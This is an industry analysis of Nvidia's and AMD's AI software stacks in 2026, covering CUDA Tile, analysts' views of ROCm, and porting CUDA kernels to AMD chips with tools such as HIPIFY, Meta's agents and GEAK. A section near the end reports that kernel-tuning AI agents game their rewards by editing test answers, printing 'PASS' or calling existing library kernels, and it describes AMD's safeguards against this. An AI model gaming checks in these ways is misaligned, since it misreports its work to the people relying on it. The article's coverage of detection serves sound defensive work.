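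CUDA Tile, the programming model that Nvidia extended to Ampere, should make such breaks less disruptive. The programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data, called tiles, and the compiler decides how to run them on a particular chip's threads and matrix circuits. Nvidia's compiler team then does much of the work of moving code to a new chip. CUDA Tile arrived in CUDA 13.1, which Nvidia called the largest update since it invented the platform.

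Nvidia has added to CUDA steadily since then. Version 13.3 brought a tool that searches for better compiler settings and makes some matrix and attention kernels up to 15% faster, according to Nvidia. In September, Nvidia added support for writing kernels in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, as its *Introducing CUDA Rust* (2026) describes. The same month, Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support and Greater Control* presented a server that supplies coding agents with current CUDA documentation and examples. It does much the same job as AMD Skills.

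CUDA 13.5 followed on 4 November. With it, Nvidia (2026) moved Rubin support from preview to production and let tile kernels exchange data directly with other GPUs in the rack. Nvidia also previewed a way for tile kernels to call older libraries written for individual threads. Its *Combine Tile Code and SIMT Library Calls in One Kernel* (2026) demonstrated this a month later. Developers can now adopt CUDA Tile without giving up those libraries.

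### Splitting decode between two kinds of chip

Shan and colleagues argue that the contest has moved from single servers to inference spread over many machines. Nvidia's main software for this is Dynamo, which assigns work to machines and coordinates KV cache transfers. At GTC, Nvidia went further and divided decode itself between two kinds of chip.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are the feed-forward part. Batching lets many conversations share one read of the feed-forward weights, but attention still has to read a separate KV cache for each conversation. If 32 people each have a 100,000-token conversation with the 80-layer model described earlier, every decode step reads the feed-forward weights once for the whole batch and also reads more than a terabyte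 of KV cache.

Nvidia therefore keeps attention on Rubin GPUs, which have plenty of memory, and moves the feed-forward part to the LPU, a chip from Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed and whose engineers it hired. Each LPU has only 500 megabytes of memory, but this is SRAM, which sits on the chip and is extremely fast. An LPX rack of 256 LPUs has 128 gigabytes, too little for even four of those 32 caches. A trillion eight-bit weights would fill about eight such racks.

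For every token, the Rubin GPUs compute a layer's attention and send the result to the LPUs, which run the feed-forward part and return the output for the next layer. At 400 tokens per second, an 80-layer model that generates one token at a time has about 31 microseconds per layer for both computations and both transfers. Ordinary networks use too much of that time determining which data to send first. The LPU's compiler avoids this delay by scheduling every transfer between LPUs in advance, down to the clock cycle. Existing CUDA kernels are presumably of little use on the LPU because it has its own compiler, so Nvidia's advantage here comes from controlling the whole system.

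Nvidia describes two other ways to combine the racks:

| Method | Rubin GPUs | LPUs | Data sent between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode | KV cache, once per turn |
| Separate attention and feed-forward | Attention, KV cache | Feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, at each full-attention layer |
| Speculative decoding | Large model, which checks the drafts | Small model, which drafts tokens | Draft tokens and corrections |

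Nvidia claims that Rubin and LPX together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its older GB200 rack. The claim applies to trillion-parameter models with 400,000 tokens of context, at 400 tokens per second per user. That speed is probably close to the older rack's limit, which would make the ratio large. Nvidia is also comparing the system with its own previous generation, not with Helios.

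The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on an LPX system in Nvidia's own data center, running the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 with 100,000 tokens of context. This is fast, but the model is small enough to fit in one LPX rack. Nvidia has published only a projected speed for a model with two trillion parameters.

Huang recommended that operators with a lot of coding and other high-value work use LPX for perhaps a quarter of their data center. He said operators that mainly want high throughput should buy only Rubin. For most inference, therefore, AMD still has to compete with Nvidia's GPUs rather than the LPU.

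On 24 August, a month after AMD launched Helios, Nvidia announced that LPX was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it. Nvidia attributed performance to "codesigning every layer of the stack", which implies that matching Rubin's specifications is not enough. This works as a reply to AMD, although the announcement doesn't mention the company.

Other companies are also pairing GPUs with specialised chips. Shan and colleagues report that AMD has a deal with the chipmaker Cerebras to separate prefill from decode for very fast responses. ABI Research describes a system from SambaNova and Intel that can hand decode to SambaNova's chips and works with any company's GPUs. Nvidia has the advantage of making both chips and the software that joins them, while AMD will have to coordinate with a partner.

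### What agents, PyTorch and large labs change

Huang said that every software engineer at Nvidia works with at least one coding agent, and in September Nvidia described using agents to translate CUDA Tile operations from Python to Rust. But agents probably help AMD more, because AMD has fewer engineers and more gaps in its software. Shan and colleagues, whose team of "2.5 engineers" used agents to fix serving engines for both companies' chips, conclude that agents help AMD offset Nvidia's larger staff. They also say that Nvidia's engineers need several layers of approval for even simple tasks, which faster coding won't fix.

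But one engineer may run dozens of agents at once, and each needs GPUs for testing. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development, even counting some 8,000 GPUs due in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's advantage may thus shift from having more engineers to having more test machines. To close that gap, AMD would have to keep chips that it could otherwise sell.

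PyTorch and Triton reduce developers' dependence on CUDA in a different way. Most people who write models in PyTorch never call CUDA directly, and Triton kernels aren't tied to Nvidia's chips. Developers who use these tools still need someone to tune the layers underneath, but they have much less of their own code to rewrite if they switch chips. CUDA Tile could reverse some of this. Like Triton, it spares programmers from managing individual threads, but Nvidia builds it for its own GPUs, so developers who choose it over Triton will write new code that ties them to Nvidia.

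The largest AI labs need Nvidia's libraries least, because they write much of their own software. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. Getting it to run is far from running it efficiently in production, but it suggests that CUDA code alone won't keep such a customer with Nvidia. PC Gamer's *Every single frontier model company will jump on Vera Rubin* quotes Huang's prediction to investors that all the leading labs would adopt Rubin immediately. They can do that and still buy from AMD. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its collaborators.

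Huang said that five very large cloud and internet companies provide about 60% of Nvidia's business. They use some of the GPUs they buy for their own models, and can afford to rewrite software for that work. They rent out others to customers who often already have CUDA programs. The remaining 40% comes from smaller clouds, governments, manufacturers and other businesses. Few of these buyers can replace a specialised library themselves, so Nvidia's broader software is likely to keep them as customers longer than it keeps the labs.

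## How analysts judged AMD's software at the July 2026 event

Analysts who covered AMD's July 2026 event mostly agreed that ROCm had improved a great deal. They disagreed about what was still holding AMD back and how much its customers' large orders proved. Several had ties to AMD or other companies in the industry.

### SemiAnalysis: from "0%" to "a great chance"

SemiAnalysis changed its verdict more than any other analyst. It gave AMD a 0% chance in its first article on ROCm and a "much more meaningful" chance about six months later. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it overcomes two problems.

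The first upgrade was based mostly on confidence in AMD's managers. Lisa Su, the chief executive, had quickly arranged calls with SemiAnalysis and later adopted many of its suggestions. The latest upgrade is based on a year of daily work with ROCm on the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X.

The original 0% was AMD's chance of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI chips. Shan and colleagues now think AMD can "do well and take market share", which it could do while remaining far behind Nvidia. They also expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing fast, because the whole market is growing. AMD has improved, but the jump from "0%" to "great" makes the change look larger than it is, because the two assessments use different definitions of success.

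One of the two problems is the slow start of Helios production. The MI455X's signals lose too much strength on the copper cables to the switches, so up to 85% of the links need retimers, chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Each rack needs more than 550 retimers, which technicians have to tune when they first start the rack. Another 1,728 cables run inside the switch trays, and any of them can fail during assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with its Blackwell racks and removed such cables from Rubin, but AMD learned of this too late to change its own design.

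The other problem is a shortage of stable GPU clusters for AMD's programmers and automated tests. Shan and colleagues report that AMD relies heavily on temporary clusters, and that engineers have to move their work when AMD switches cloud companies. Around the time of the event, AMD's leaders took machines away from the team that works on vLLM, which set back its effort to bring gating tests for AMD chips to at least 90% parity with those for CUDA.

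The slow start of Helios makes the shortage of test capacity worse, because AMD's developers and its customers both need the few racks that exist. Neither problem lies in ROCm's code. SemiAnalysis has been pressing AMD's leaders about test capacity every couple of months.

### SemiAnalysis's stake in the result

SemiAnalysis probably knows AMD's software better than the other analysts do, but it is also more involved in it. The firm sells research subscriptions and maintains a forecasting model of the AI chip market. It also runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that compares how fast and how cheaply different chips run openly available models. Its staff write fixes for the serving engines it tests, and in spring 2026 they helped AMD get its changes accepted into NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving KV caches between machines. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes several years of work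 with AMD's software developers "to modernize their development principles".

When SemiAnalysis reports that AMD has improved, it is partly judging the results of its own advice. AMD also has a strong reason to do well on InferenceX, and its tuning system, Hyperloom, takes its performance targets from the benchmark. Shan and colleagues welcome this because InferenceX is meant to track the standard open engines, so any gains there should reach customers. But tuning to the benchmark could also raise AMD's scores faster than it helps customers whose workloads are different.

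The article that gives AMD a great chance also reports missed deadlines, manufacturing trouble and an accuracy fault that AMD has declined to prioritise. Outsiders can check much of the evidence because the benchmark results and code fixes are public. These findings deserve more trust than the headline odds, for which Shan and colleagues show no calculation.

### Whether porting is still the obstacle

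Two analysts at the event disagreed about how much CUDA still protects Nvidia. In SiliconANGLE's *AMD moves beyond challenger status in the race for AI platform leadership* (2026), Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis said that AI translation of CUDA programs, along with tools such as Triton, was making Nvidia's moat "less of a factor". Sarbjeet Johal of Stackpane replied that AMD couldn't match 18 years of work in one or two, and that "developers live by the libraries". AMD sponsored the broadcast, although SiliconANGLE says sponsors have no control over its content.

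O'Donnell and Johal were partly talking about different software, since O'Donnell meant a company's own CUDA programs and Johal meant the Nvidia libraries those programs call. Johal's objection therefore matters most to buyers in specialised fields.

Gergs and Belkhit (2026) of ABI Research took a position between the two in *Advancing AI 2026*. They see ROCm.AI as a direct response to "the perceived cost and complexity of porting, tuning, and maintaining workloads" on chips other than Nvidia's. They think it could bring many more users to ROCm, but only if AMD shows that the tools are reliable in production, with clear documentation, repeatable deployment examples, and customers who have measured real gains. Gergs and Belkhit attended as AMD's guests, though they say they wrote independently and that AMD didn't commission the article. The invitation may have made their article more favorable,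 but the conditions they set are demanding.

NAND Research proposed a more specific test of whether coding agents can port production CUDA programs as faithfully as AMD's isolated benchmarks suggest. It expects agents to reduce porting work, but how much depends on how well they handle ROCm's quirks. For now, it considers ROCm's practical parity with CUDA "unproven outside AMD's demonstrations". Its one figure for ROCm.AI, a 38% gain in token throughput from Hyperloom, comes from an internal AMD demonstration. NAND Research discloses that it works for many technology companies, which may include those it writes about.

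TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* notes that such tools reduce the manual work of setting up and tuning a model, but the results still depend on AMD's compilers, libraries and kernels. If the attention kernel is slow and an agent can't write a better one, the model will still run slowly, even if the agent follows AMD's instructions perfectly.

IDC (2026) argues that AMD's success may depend as much on software vendors certifying and tuning their applications for its chips as on faster processors. A coding agent can help a vendor prepare its product for ROCm, but businesses that buy finished software also need the vendor to commit to supporting them when they run it there.

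xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* observes that AMD has brought the MI455X's design closer to Nvidia's, but advertises the chip's speed and efficiency rather than the easier move from CUDA that this should allow. Perhaps AMD thinks its biggest customers, who write many of their own kernels, care more about speed.

### Whether single-machine results still matter

Shan and colleagues credit AMD with real progress in running a model well on one server. But they think the competition has moved to inference across many machines, and that AMD is "fighting yesterday's war" if it improves only its single-server results. AMD has most of the techniques needed for inference across many machines, but they still don't work together dependably.

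In *AMD's Helios gains ground in challenge to Nvidia's CUDA*, published in the Taiwanese electronics trade newspaper DIGITIMES, Liang (2026) thought AMD now had a chance to turn better software into market share. Liang named two remaining hurdles: whether ROCm can run stably in large clusters, and whether AMD can mass-produce Helios and ship it on time. A fast benchmark result doesn't establish stability, because a benchmark may run briefly on eight GPUs, while a commercial service has to run for months on hundreds, where rare faults become common.

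NAND Research is more positive about distributed inference. It credits AMD with support in vLLM, SGLang and llm-d, which manages inference across a cluster, and says this reduces the custom engineering that customers used to need. The two firms disagree partly because NAND Research looks at the functions AMD has released, while SemiAnalysis runs them in combination and finds which ones break, which gives SemiAnalysis the better evidence on this point.

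In *AMD Advancing AI 2026*, written for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) wanted to see the higher-level software that will decide where each piece of an AI agent's work runs inside a Helios rack. That work moves back and forth between GPUs, which run the model, and CPUs, which run the programs the agent calls. AMD's ROCm announcements dealt mainly with keeping GPUs busy, so Burke judged the software for agents "still an outline". Futurum says it works or has worked for companies mentioned in the article.

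Single-server results still matter a great deal to a business that will only buy one server. NAND Research notes that such buyers can choose the MI440X, sold as an eight-GPU server, or the MI350P, a card for existing machines, instead of a Helios rack. They can largely ignore the problems with distributed inference. However, the MI440X shares the MI455X's new architecture, so good results on an MI355X don't guarantee good results on the MI440X.

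### Whether late hardware outweighs better software

SemiAnalysis and AMD had argued about Helios's timetable since early 2026. In a report that The Next Platform (2026) quoted in February, SemiAnalysis forecast samples and low-volume production in the second half of the year, but no mass production, and no tokens from racks in commercial use, until the second quarter of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*, Elangovan replied that the assessment was "still wrong" and that AMD was on target for the second half of 2026.

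At the July event, AMD announced that Helios was in "full production". The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) puts the first shipments at the end of the third quarter. Analysts understood the schedule differently. NAND Research wrote that systems were already shipping, while TBR expected shipments to begin late in the third quarter and increase in the fourth. Gergs and Belkhit understood AMD to have confirmed only engineering samples for 2026, with volume production growing through 2027, close to SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast.

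On 4 November, Hsiao (2026) reported in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* that AMD had highlighted its first revenue-generating Helios shipments on its earnings call. AMD therefore kept its promise to ship in 2026. But SemiAnalysis had also allowed for small volumes in 2026, so these shipments don't show which side was right about mass production. They also meet only part of Liang's second hurdle, which includes mass production.

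A delay to Helios would hurt AMD's software as well as its sales. Outside developers can't tune kernels properly for a machine they don't have, and Shan and colleagues expect Nvidia's Rubin racks to be serving users at scale before Helios does. Laboratories that use both will then probably tune their models for Rubin first. But AMD's work on the shared serving engines is useful however late the racks are, and it helps everyone who already owns an MI355X. Better software matters more to those owners than a delay to Helios, though the delay may well matter more to a company waiting to fill a new data center.

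Some of the coverage dealt mainly with AMD's Helios hardware. Singal's *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (2026), published by Network World two days before the main presentation, quotes Pareekh Jain, who runs a consulting firm. Jain expected Nvidia's Rubin rack to have faster inference and a faster connection between chips, and Helios to have more memory and better value for its price and power use. Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* (2026) presents AMD as a counterweight to Nvidia's integrated systems and lists the new ROCm tools without judging how mature they are. Neither report is much help in judging ROCm, although Jain's point about value assumes that the software can make good use of the hardware.

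Analysts were cautious about AMD's value claims. AMD advertises up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the leading competing system, but TBR points out that this figure is a projection from estimated speeds and hourly prices. Burke called the claim "vendor math against an unshipped competitor". NAND Research complained more broadly that every headline benchmark at the event came from AMD's laboratories. Only tests on delivered racks running the ROCm release that customers get can verify AMD's claims.

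### How far customer deals count as proof

By ABI Research's count, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have publicly committed to about 14 gigawatts of AMD computing capacity. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* treats agreements like these as validation of the platform. TBR says they establish Helios as "a credible second source", meaning a supplier that buyers can use alongside Nvidia, but doesn't think they prove that customers will make AMD their primary platform for a broad range of work. It also notes that the announcements range from testing to deployments with fixed dates.

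NAND Research calls the deals "proof points", but adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all have commitments to Nvidia too. A company might order AMD chips because it can't get enough of Nvidia's, or to strengthen its position in price negotiations, even if it thinks ROCm is clearly worse than CUDA.

AMD has also made these deals very attractive financially. It has offered OpenAI and Meta share-based rebates, so they can afford to spend heavily on repairing software, and it plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft's endorsement may overlap with OpenAI's, since Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will be the main user of the Helios racks in Microsoft's cloud.

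The orders are good evidence that a few highly skilled buyers expect to get Helios working, but much weaker evidence that a standard ROCm release will satisfy a company with no kernel engineers. TBR links the two in one of its conditions, which is that AMD puts the improvements it makes for individual customers into standard ROCm releases. It also wants to see follow-on orders, which would be more convincing than the first ones because the customers will have used the software by then.

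### Verdicts from August to December 2026

SemiAnalysis returned to the subject on 24 August in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which examined whether CUDA's advantage holds for AI agents and launched a version of InferenceX that replays real sessions with coding agents. These sessions have far longer prompts than the older tests and put heavy demands on the software that stores and moves KV caches.

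The results varied widely by model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that until 21 August, AMD's MI355X running SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar. The B200 then moved ahead after Nvidia and the software company Inferact improved vLLM. Even before that date, the B200 had done better than the MI355X when both ran SGLang. SemiAnalysis called the contest "a close race rather than a settled one".

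AMD did much worse on another model, GLM 5.3. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found Nvidia up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user when both companies' chips ran SGLang. It called this "a snapshot, not a verdict", because AMD's software was changing quickly. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, the MI355X beat even Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the range. AMD needed its own engine, ATOM, for this result, and SemiAnalysis says most AI labs don't want to run ATOM in production.

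These results support both the July view that AMD can now compete on some models and the complaint that its best work often stays outside the standard engines. They can't show whether SemiAnalysis was right about AMD's prospects with Helios, because AMD's results come from the MI355X.

It is unclear whether ABI Research, TBR, NAND Research or Constellation has changed its view since the event. December 2026 is too early to judge most of the analysts' conditions. Burke expected tests in production to confirm or refute AMD's claims within two quarters, or by about the end of January 2027. TBR's conditions cover 12 to 18 months, and NAND Research is waiting for independent benchmarks and the number of racks AMD ships in 2027.

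## How hard it is to move CUDA code to AMD chips

In July, NAND Research said the test for AMD was whether coding agents could port production CUDA programs. Meta provided much of the answer in October, after moving the training of many recommendation models from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), written by Meta and AMD employees, most of them from Meta, describes the move. It reports that most CUDA programs run on AMD's GPUs with little manual work, but many run slowly until somebody rewrites parts of them to suit AMD's design.

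### Translating a program, step by step

A port usually starts with a survey of the code. HIPIFY, AMD's set of translation tools, can scan a program without changing it and list the CUDA calls it can convert. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* shows a scan of a small Nvidia sample program. The scan found 15 convertible CUDA references in 512 lines and gave no warnings.

The tools then rewrite the calls. `cudaMalloc`, which reserves GPU memory, becomes `hipMalloc`, and `cudaMemcpy`, which copies data, becomes `hipMemcpy`. The kernels often need few changes because HIP uses the same keywords and launch syntax as CUDA. HIPIFY comes in two versions. hipify-clang parses the program as a compiler would, so it needs valid code and a CUDA installation. hipify-perl only matches text, so it's easier to set up and works on broken code, but it catches fewer errors. AMD's *HIPIFY documentation* also lists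 hipify_torch, which the PyTorch project wrote for its own code. A company can run these tools once and then maintain the HIP version, or keep its CUDA source and translate it again for every build.

Next, the programmer compiles the result for a particular AMD chip, which often produces errors. HIPIFY can miss header files that other headers include, and AMD's compiler lacks some of nvcc's options. ENCCS's *Porting Applications to HIP*, an older set of AMD training slides, warns that the tools also don't change build scripts. Meta gives this work to AI agents, which compile the code, read the error messages, make a fix and try again until the build succeeds.

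The program also needs substitutes for Nvidia's libraries and for anything else that HIPIFY can't convert:

| In the CUDA program | AMD's counterpart | Work left for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CUDA calls | HIP calls | Usually little |
| cuBLAS | hipBLAS, or rocBLAS directly | Test and retune |
| NCCL | RCCL, with the same interface | Test at the intended scale |
| cuDNN | MIOpen, with a different interface | Rewrite the calls |
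| Passages written in PTX, Nvidia's intermediate language | None | Rewrite by hand or with an agent |
| A library with no HIP version | None | Find or write a replacement |

The cuDNN row matters less for programs that use PyTorch, which already makes the right calls for each vendor. AMD's *HIP Porting Guide* mentions the missing interface because some programs call cuDNN directly.

Finally, somebody has to check the converted program's results, because HIPIFY never runs it. One common fault comes from the size of the groups in which threads run, called warps. CUDA programs often use a 32-bit number to record which threads in a warp are active, with one bit per thread. AMD's Instinct chips before the MI455X have 64 threads in a warp, so a 32-bit number can record only half of them. The program still compiles but can return wrong answers. AMD recommends using a type that is 64 bits wide on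 those chips and 32 bits wide on others.

None of these steps is very difficult for a coding agent, and the amount of code matters less than it used to. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. They ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, and many companies' CUDA programs are smaller. But Bun runs on ordinary processors, where compilers do most of the work of fitting code to the chip. GPU programmers do more of that work themselves, so translated CUDA code keeps choices they made for Nvidia chips, which may not suit AMD's.

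### Why translated code can run slowly

Some of these choices are simple settings. In CUDA, a programmer can write `__launch_bounds__(256, 4)` to ask for room for at least four blocks of up to 256 threads on each of the GPU's processors. HIP also takes two numbers, but the second counts wavefronts (groups of threads that run together) on each execution unit, a smaller part of the chip. By AMD's formula, the right value on a chip with 64-thread wavefronts is 4 × 256 ÷ (64 × 2), or 8. If the programmer leaves the 4 in place, the program still works, but it is compiled for half as much parallel work as it should be.

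Other choices affect how a kernel divides its data. One of Meta's kernels used a whole 64-thread wavefront to copy each row of a table. Many rows were too short to occupy every thread, which left some idle. Meta's engineers made each wavefront behave like two groups of 32 and handle several rows at once, which made the kernel 16–24% faster.

The most serious failures come from methods that work well on Nvidia's chips but badly on AMD's. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a kernel that checks the inputs to a recommendation model. The model's tables hold a row of numbers for each user, page or other item, and the model looks up rows by position. The kernel checks that every position exists, corrects any that don't and counts the errors.

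Each thread checks some of the positions and keeps its own count. In the original version, every thread that has found an error then uses an atomic addition to add its count to one shared counter in the GPU's memory. An atomic addition finishes before another thread can change the counter, so no count gets lost. A block in this kernel has 1,024 threads and a typical job has thousands of blocks, so millions of threads may have to wait for the same counter.

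On the B200, these additions happen in a single shared cache. The MI350X has eight compute dies, each with its own cache, and the dies must exchange messages to keep the counter consistent. When Meta's engineers raised the share of bad positions from zero to 20%, the kernel took 3.3 times as long on the B200 and 8.5 times as long on the MI350X.

HIPIFY had translated the addition correctly. The remedy was to change the method so that each block works out its own total first:

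1. Each thread writes its count to fast memory that the whole block shares.
2. Half of the threads each add another thread's count to their own, which turns 1,024 counts into 512.
3. The block repeats this until it has one total. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, it takes ten steps.
4. One thread adds the block's total to the global counter.

The rewritten kernel makes one global addition per block instead of up to 1,024, which cuts the number in a typical batch from about a million to about a thousand. With 10% of positions bad, the kernel's time on the MI350X fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds. With 20% bad, the rewritten kernel on the MI350X was 1.75 times as fast as the B200's version. The B200 appears to have been running the original method, so it might gain from the same change.

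This fix could not be applied to another of Meta's kernels. During training, its threads add corrections to many different table rows, so there is no single total to work out in advance. Meta's engineers instead let each thread keep its two most recent rows in registers and combine successive changes to the same row. This gained only 4–11%, and the kernel still ran slowly when many threads changed the same rows. The MI350X can be more than ten times slower than the B200 on kernels where many threads compete to make atomic additions to the same data, but it matches or beats the B200 on kernels that use no atomic additions and depend on memory bandwidth.

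Better porting can't fix every slow operation. Matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X, partly because it has no circuits for TF32, a number format that some of Meta's models use, and must emulate each TF32 multiplication with three lower-precision ones. AMD's library is also less mature than Nvidia's cuBLAS for matrices with unusual shapes. Faster kernels elsewhere made up for the slower multiplications on average across Meta's models, but not in every model. Newer models use TF32 less, and AMD can improve its library.

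### Meta's kernel agents

Meta has too many specialised kernels for its experts to tune each one, so the experts wrote down their methods as "skills" for agents. Each skill describes a fault, when a fix applies and a template for the new code. One skill, for example, covers summing within a block before updating a shared counter.

The agents first record inputs from production, reproduce the slow kernel outside the model and profile it. They then match the fault they find to a skill. Finally, they write several new versions of the kernel, reject any whose results differ too much from the original's and time the rest on production workloads.

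Their best example is an attention kernel for inputs of varying length. Its backward pass, which works out how the model's weights should change, took 32 milliseconds on the MI350X, about twice as long as on the B200. The profile showed that atomic additions took most of the time, because several parts of the attention calculation were adding to the same results. The agent rewrote the kernel to collect each total in the chip's registers and write it to memory once. This cut the time to 14 milliseconds, making the MI350X 15–20% faster than the B200 on this kernel.

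The whole model then trained 25% faster. For one kernel to have that effect, it must have taken about 36% of the training time beforehand, assuming nothing else ran alongside it. A few kernels like this can make a ported model look hopelessly slow, even if the rest of the port is good.

Meta applied the agents to dozens of production kernels, all written in Triton, and more than 80% of the attempts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues say the results came close to those of experts and took about a tenth of the development time. They don't define success exactly or give an average speedup, so the 80% isn't necessarily the share of kernels that now match Nvidia's. The agents also started with skills written by people who already understood the MI350X. But experts need to write each skill only once, and Meta has adapted the one for atomic additions to its own MTIA chips, where it typically makes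 such kernels about ten times as fast.

### What GEAK has achieved

AMD offers customers a similar system in GEAK, the part of Hyperloom that rewrites kernels. Earlier versions tried to speed up one kernel at a time. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a redesign that aims to speed up the whole model, because a faster kernel may make almost no difference to the model's overall speed. Making a kernel five times as fast saves only 1.6% of total GPU time if the kernel takes 2% of that time, while a 15% speedup saves almost 8% if the kernel takes 60%.

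GEAK v4 therefore profiles a running model server and ranks the kernels by how much time it could save. It tries cheap changes to the server's settings first, then other existing kernels, and writes new code only where the likely gain justifies it. It keeps a change only if the server as a whole gets faster. AMD reports these gains in throughput, among others:

| Model | GPU | Engine | Change to the main bottleneck | Gain |
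|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MI300X | SGLang | From Triton to FlyDSL | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | MI300X | SGLang | From Triton to Composable Kernel | 60% |
| MiniMax M3 | MI355X | vLLM | Better Triton code | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | MI300 | SGLang | Better Triton code | 25% |

In MiniMax M3, GEAK found a kernel using the chip's matrix circuits to multiply a matrix by a single column of numbers. These circuits are built for larger blocks, and ordinary multiplication and addition were faster. GEAK also split another kernel's data into smaller pieces that suited AMD's matrix circuits better. Together, the changes cut the usual wait for the first token from 1.9 seconds to 0.9.

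Outside AMD, Shan and colleagues reviewed notes GEAK had saved from its runs and found more modest results. In one case on the MI355X, rewriting a matrix multiplication used in decode made the whole workload about 21.8% faster. In another, GEAK couldn't make the grouped multiplications that run a model's experts more than about 1.1 times as fast, and most of the largest models depend heavily on these operations. The limit may not apply everywhere, since the Kimi K2.6 gain came from an expert kernel on an older chip.

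GEAK's speedups also depend on how slow the original code was. AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* describes how agents converted DeepSeek V4's attention from PyTorch to Triton. Their first Triton kernel for decode ran at 0.66 times the speed of the PyTorch code. After four rounds of changes, it ran at 4.94 times the speed of the PyTorch code. But the PyTorch code came from another project's tests, where its purpose was to provide correct answers, so a large speedup over it is not very impressive.

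The comparison inside SGLang is more useful because the new kernel replaced one that people could use. Throughput rose by 16% to 110%, with larger gains when more requests ran at once. At 32 simultaneous requests, the average wait for the first token fell from 34.6 seconds to 9.3. Few operators would have accepted the original wait, so the old kernel had probably never been tuned much for this chip. GEAK is very good at fixing neglected code like this, which AMD has more of than Nvidia.

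AMD also gives evidence that GEAK's procedure improves on what the underlying model can do alone. On a set of kernels that dominate real inference, Claude Code achieved an average speedup of 1.09 times without GEAK, compared with 1.33 times for GEAK v4. On the same kernels, GEAK's average speedup rose from 1.30 times after 47 minutes to 1.51 times after 104 minutes. A customer who rents GPUs would have to weigh the cost of these searches against the savings, which are largest for a model that runs on many machines.

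### Guarding against false speedups

An agent rewarded for a faster kernel may find a way to earn the reward without speeding up the kernel. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of agents that tune serving engines, explains that agents learn to exploit any defect in the speed measurement because the measured speed is also their reward.

AMD has had to guard against AI agents that cheat when asked to write or improve kernels. According to Shan and colleagues, its GEAK tool now has a mode that discards an agent's changes to the test files, so the agent can't make a wrong kernel pass by changing the expected answers. Another AMD tool, Apex, looks for code that just prints "PASS". It also bans calls to certain libraries, because an agent told to improve a Triton kernel could otherwise call an existing kernel in hipBLASLt and claim the speedup. Some faults were in AMD's own tools. GEAK, for example,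 used to time the original kernel in some cases instead of the agent's new one.

GEAK v4 no longer relies on an agent's report of its own results. A second agent applies the change to a clean copy of the code and times it against the original. The first agent can't edit the reference answers or see the project's earlier versions. Each GPU runs only one job at a time, so other work doesn't distort the timings. AMD also ran existing tests on DeepSeek V4's attention kernels, which passed all 304 for prefill and all 4,748 for decode. The model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems barely changed.

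AMD's *AgentKernelArena* presents an open-source system for comparing agents fairly by giving them the same tasks and scoring them in the same way. AMD has used it to compare six combinations of agent and model across 44 tasks on the MI300X. Companies that use their own agents will also need good tests, and those without them will have to write them before they can trust a port. For some older CUDA programs, writing the tests may take longer than translating the code.

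### Triton and other portable languages

Companies that write their kernels in a portable language such as Triton can avoid much of this translation. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, also produces Triton code. Meta's attention kernels were already in Triton, so they ran on the MI350X without HIPIFY.

The Triton kernels still needed retuning for AMD's MI350X. Nvidia's recent chips have a special circuit for moving data, so a kernel can benefit from loading data four to seven steps ahead. The MI350X has no such circuit and works best loading about two steps ahead. Meta's engineers also arranged for neighbouring pieces of work to run on the same die so they could share a cache. These and similar changes cut one attention kernel's forward pass from 1.47 milliseconds to 0.59 and made another kernel 3.2 times as fast. Both kernels then ran faster on the MI350X than on Nvidia's B200.

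Inductor's automatically generated kernels were harder to improve. Zhang and colleagues made some about a tenth faster, but those for transformers, the design behind language models, remained 30% slower than on the B200. Many of Inductor's built-in rules came from years of tuning on Nvidia's chips. Meta and AMD have contributed their improvements to the public versions of PyTorch and Triton, so other customers can use them.

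GEAK achieved its large gains on the two Qwen models by replacing a portable Triton kernel in each with one written in a language or library made for AMD's GPUs. A company that does this gets a faster model but must maintain a separate kernel for each vendor. For DeepSeek V4, however, the faster kernel was written in Triton and replaced one in TileLang, another high-level kernel language. Portable languages can therefore perform well on AMD's chips if someone tunes the code for those chips.

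### Compiling CUDA directly for AMD

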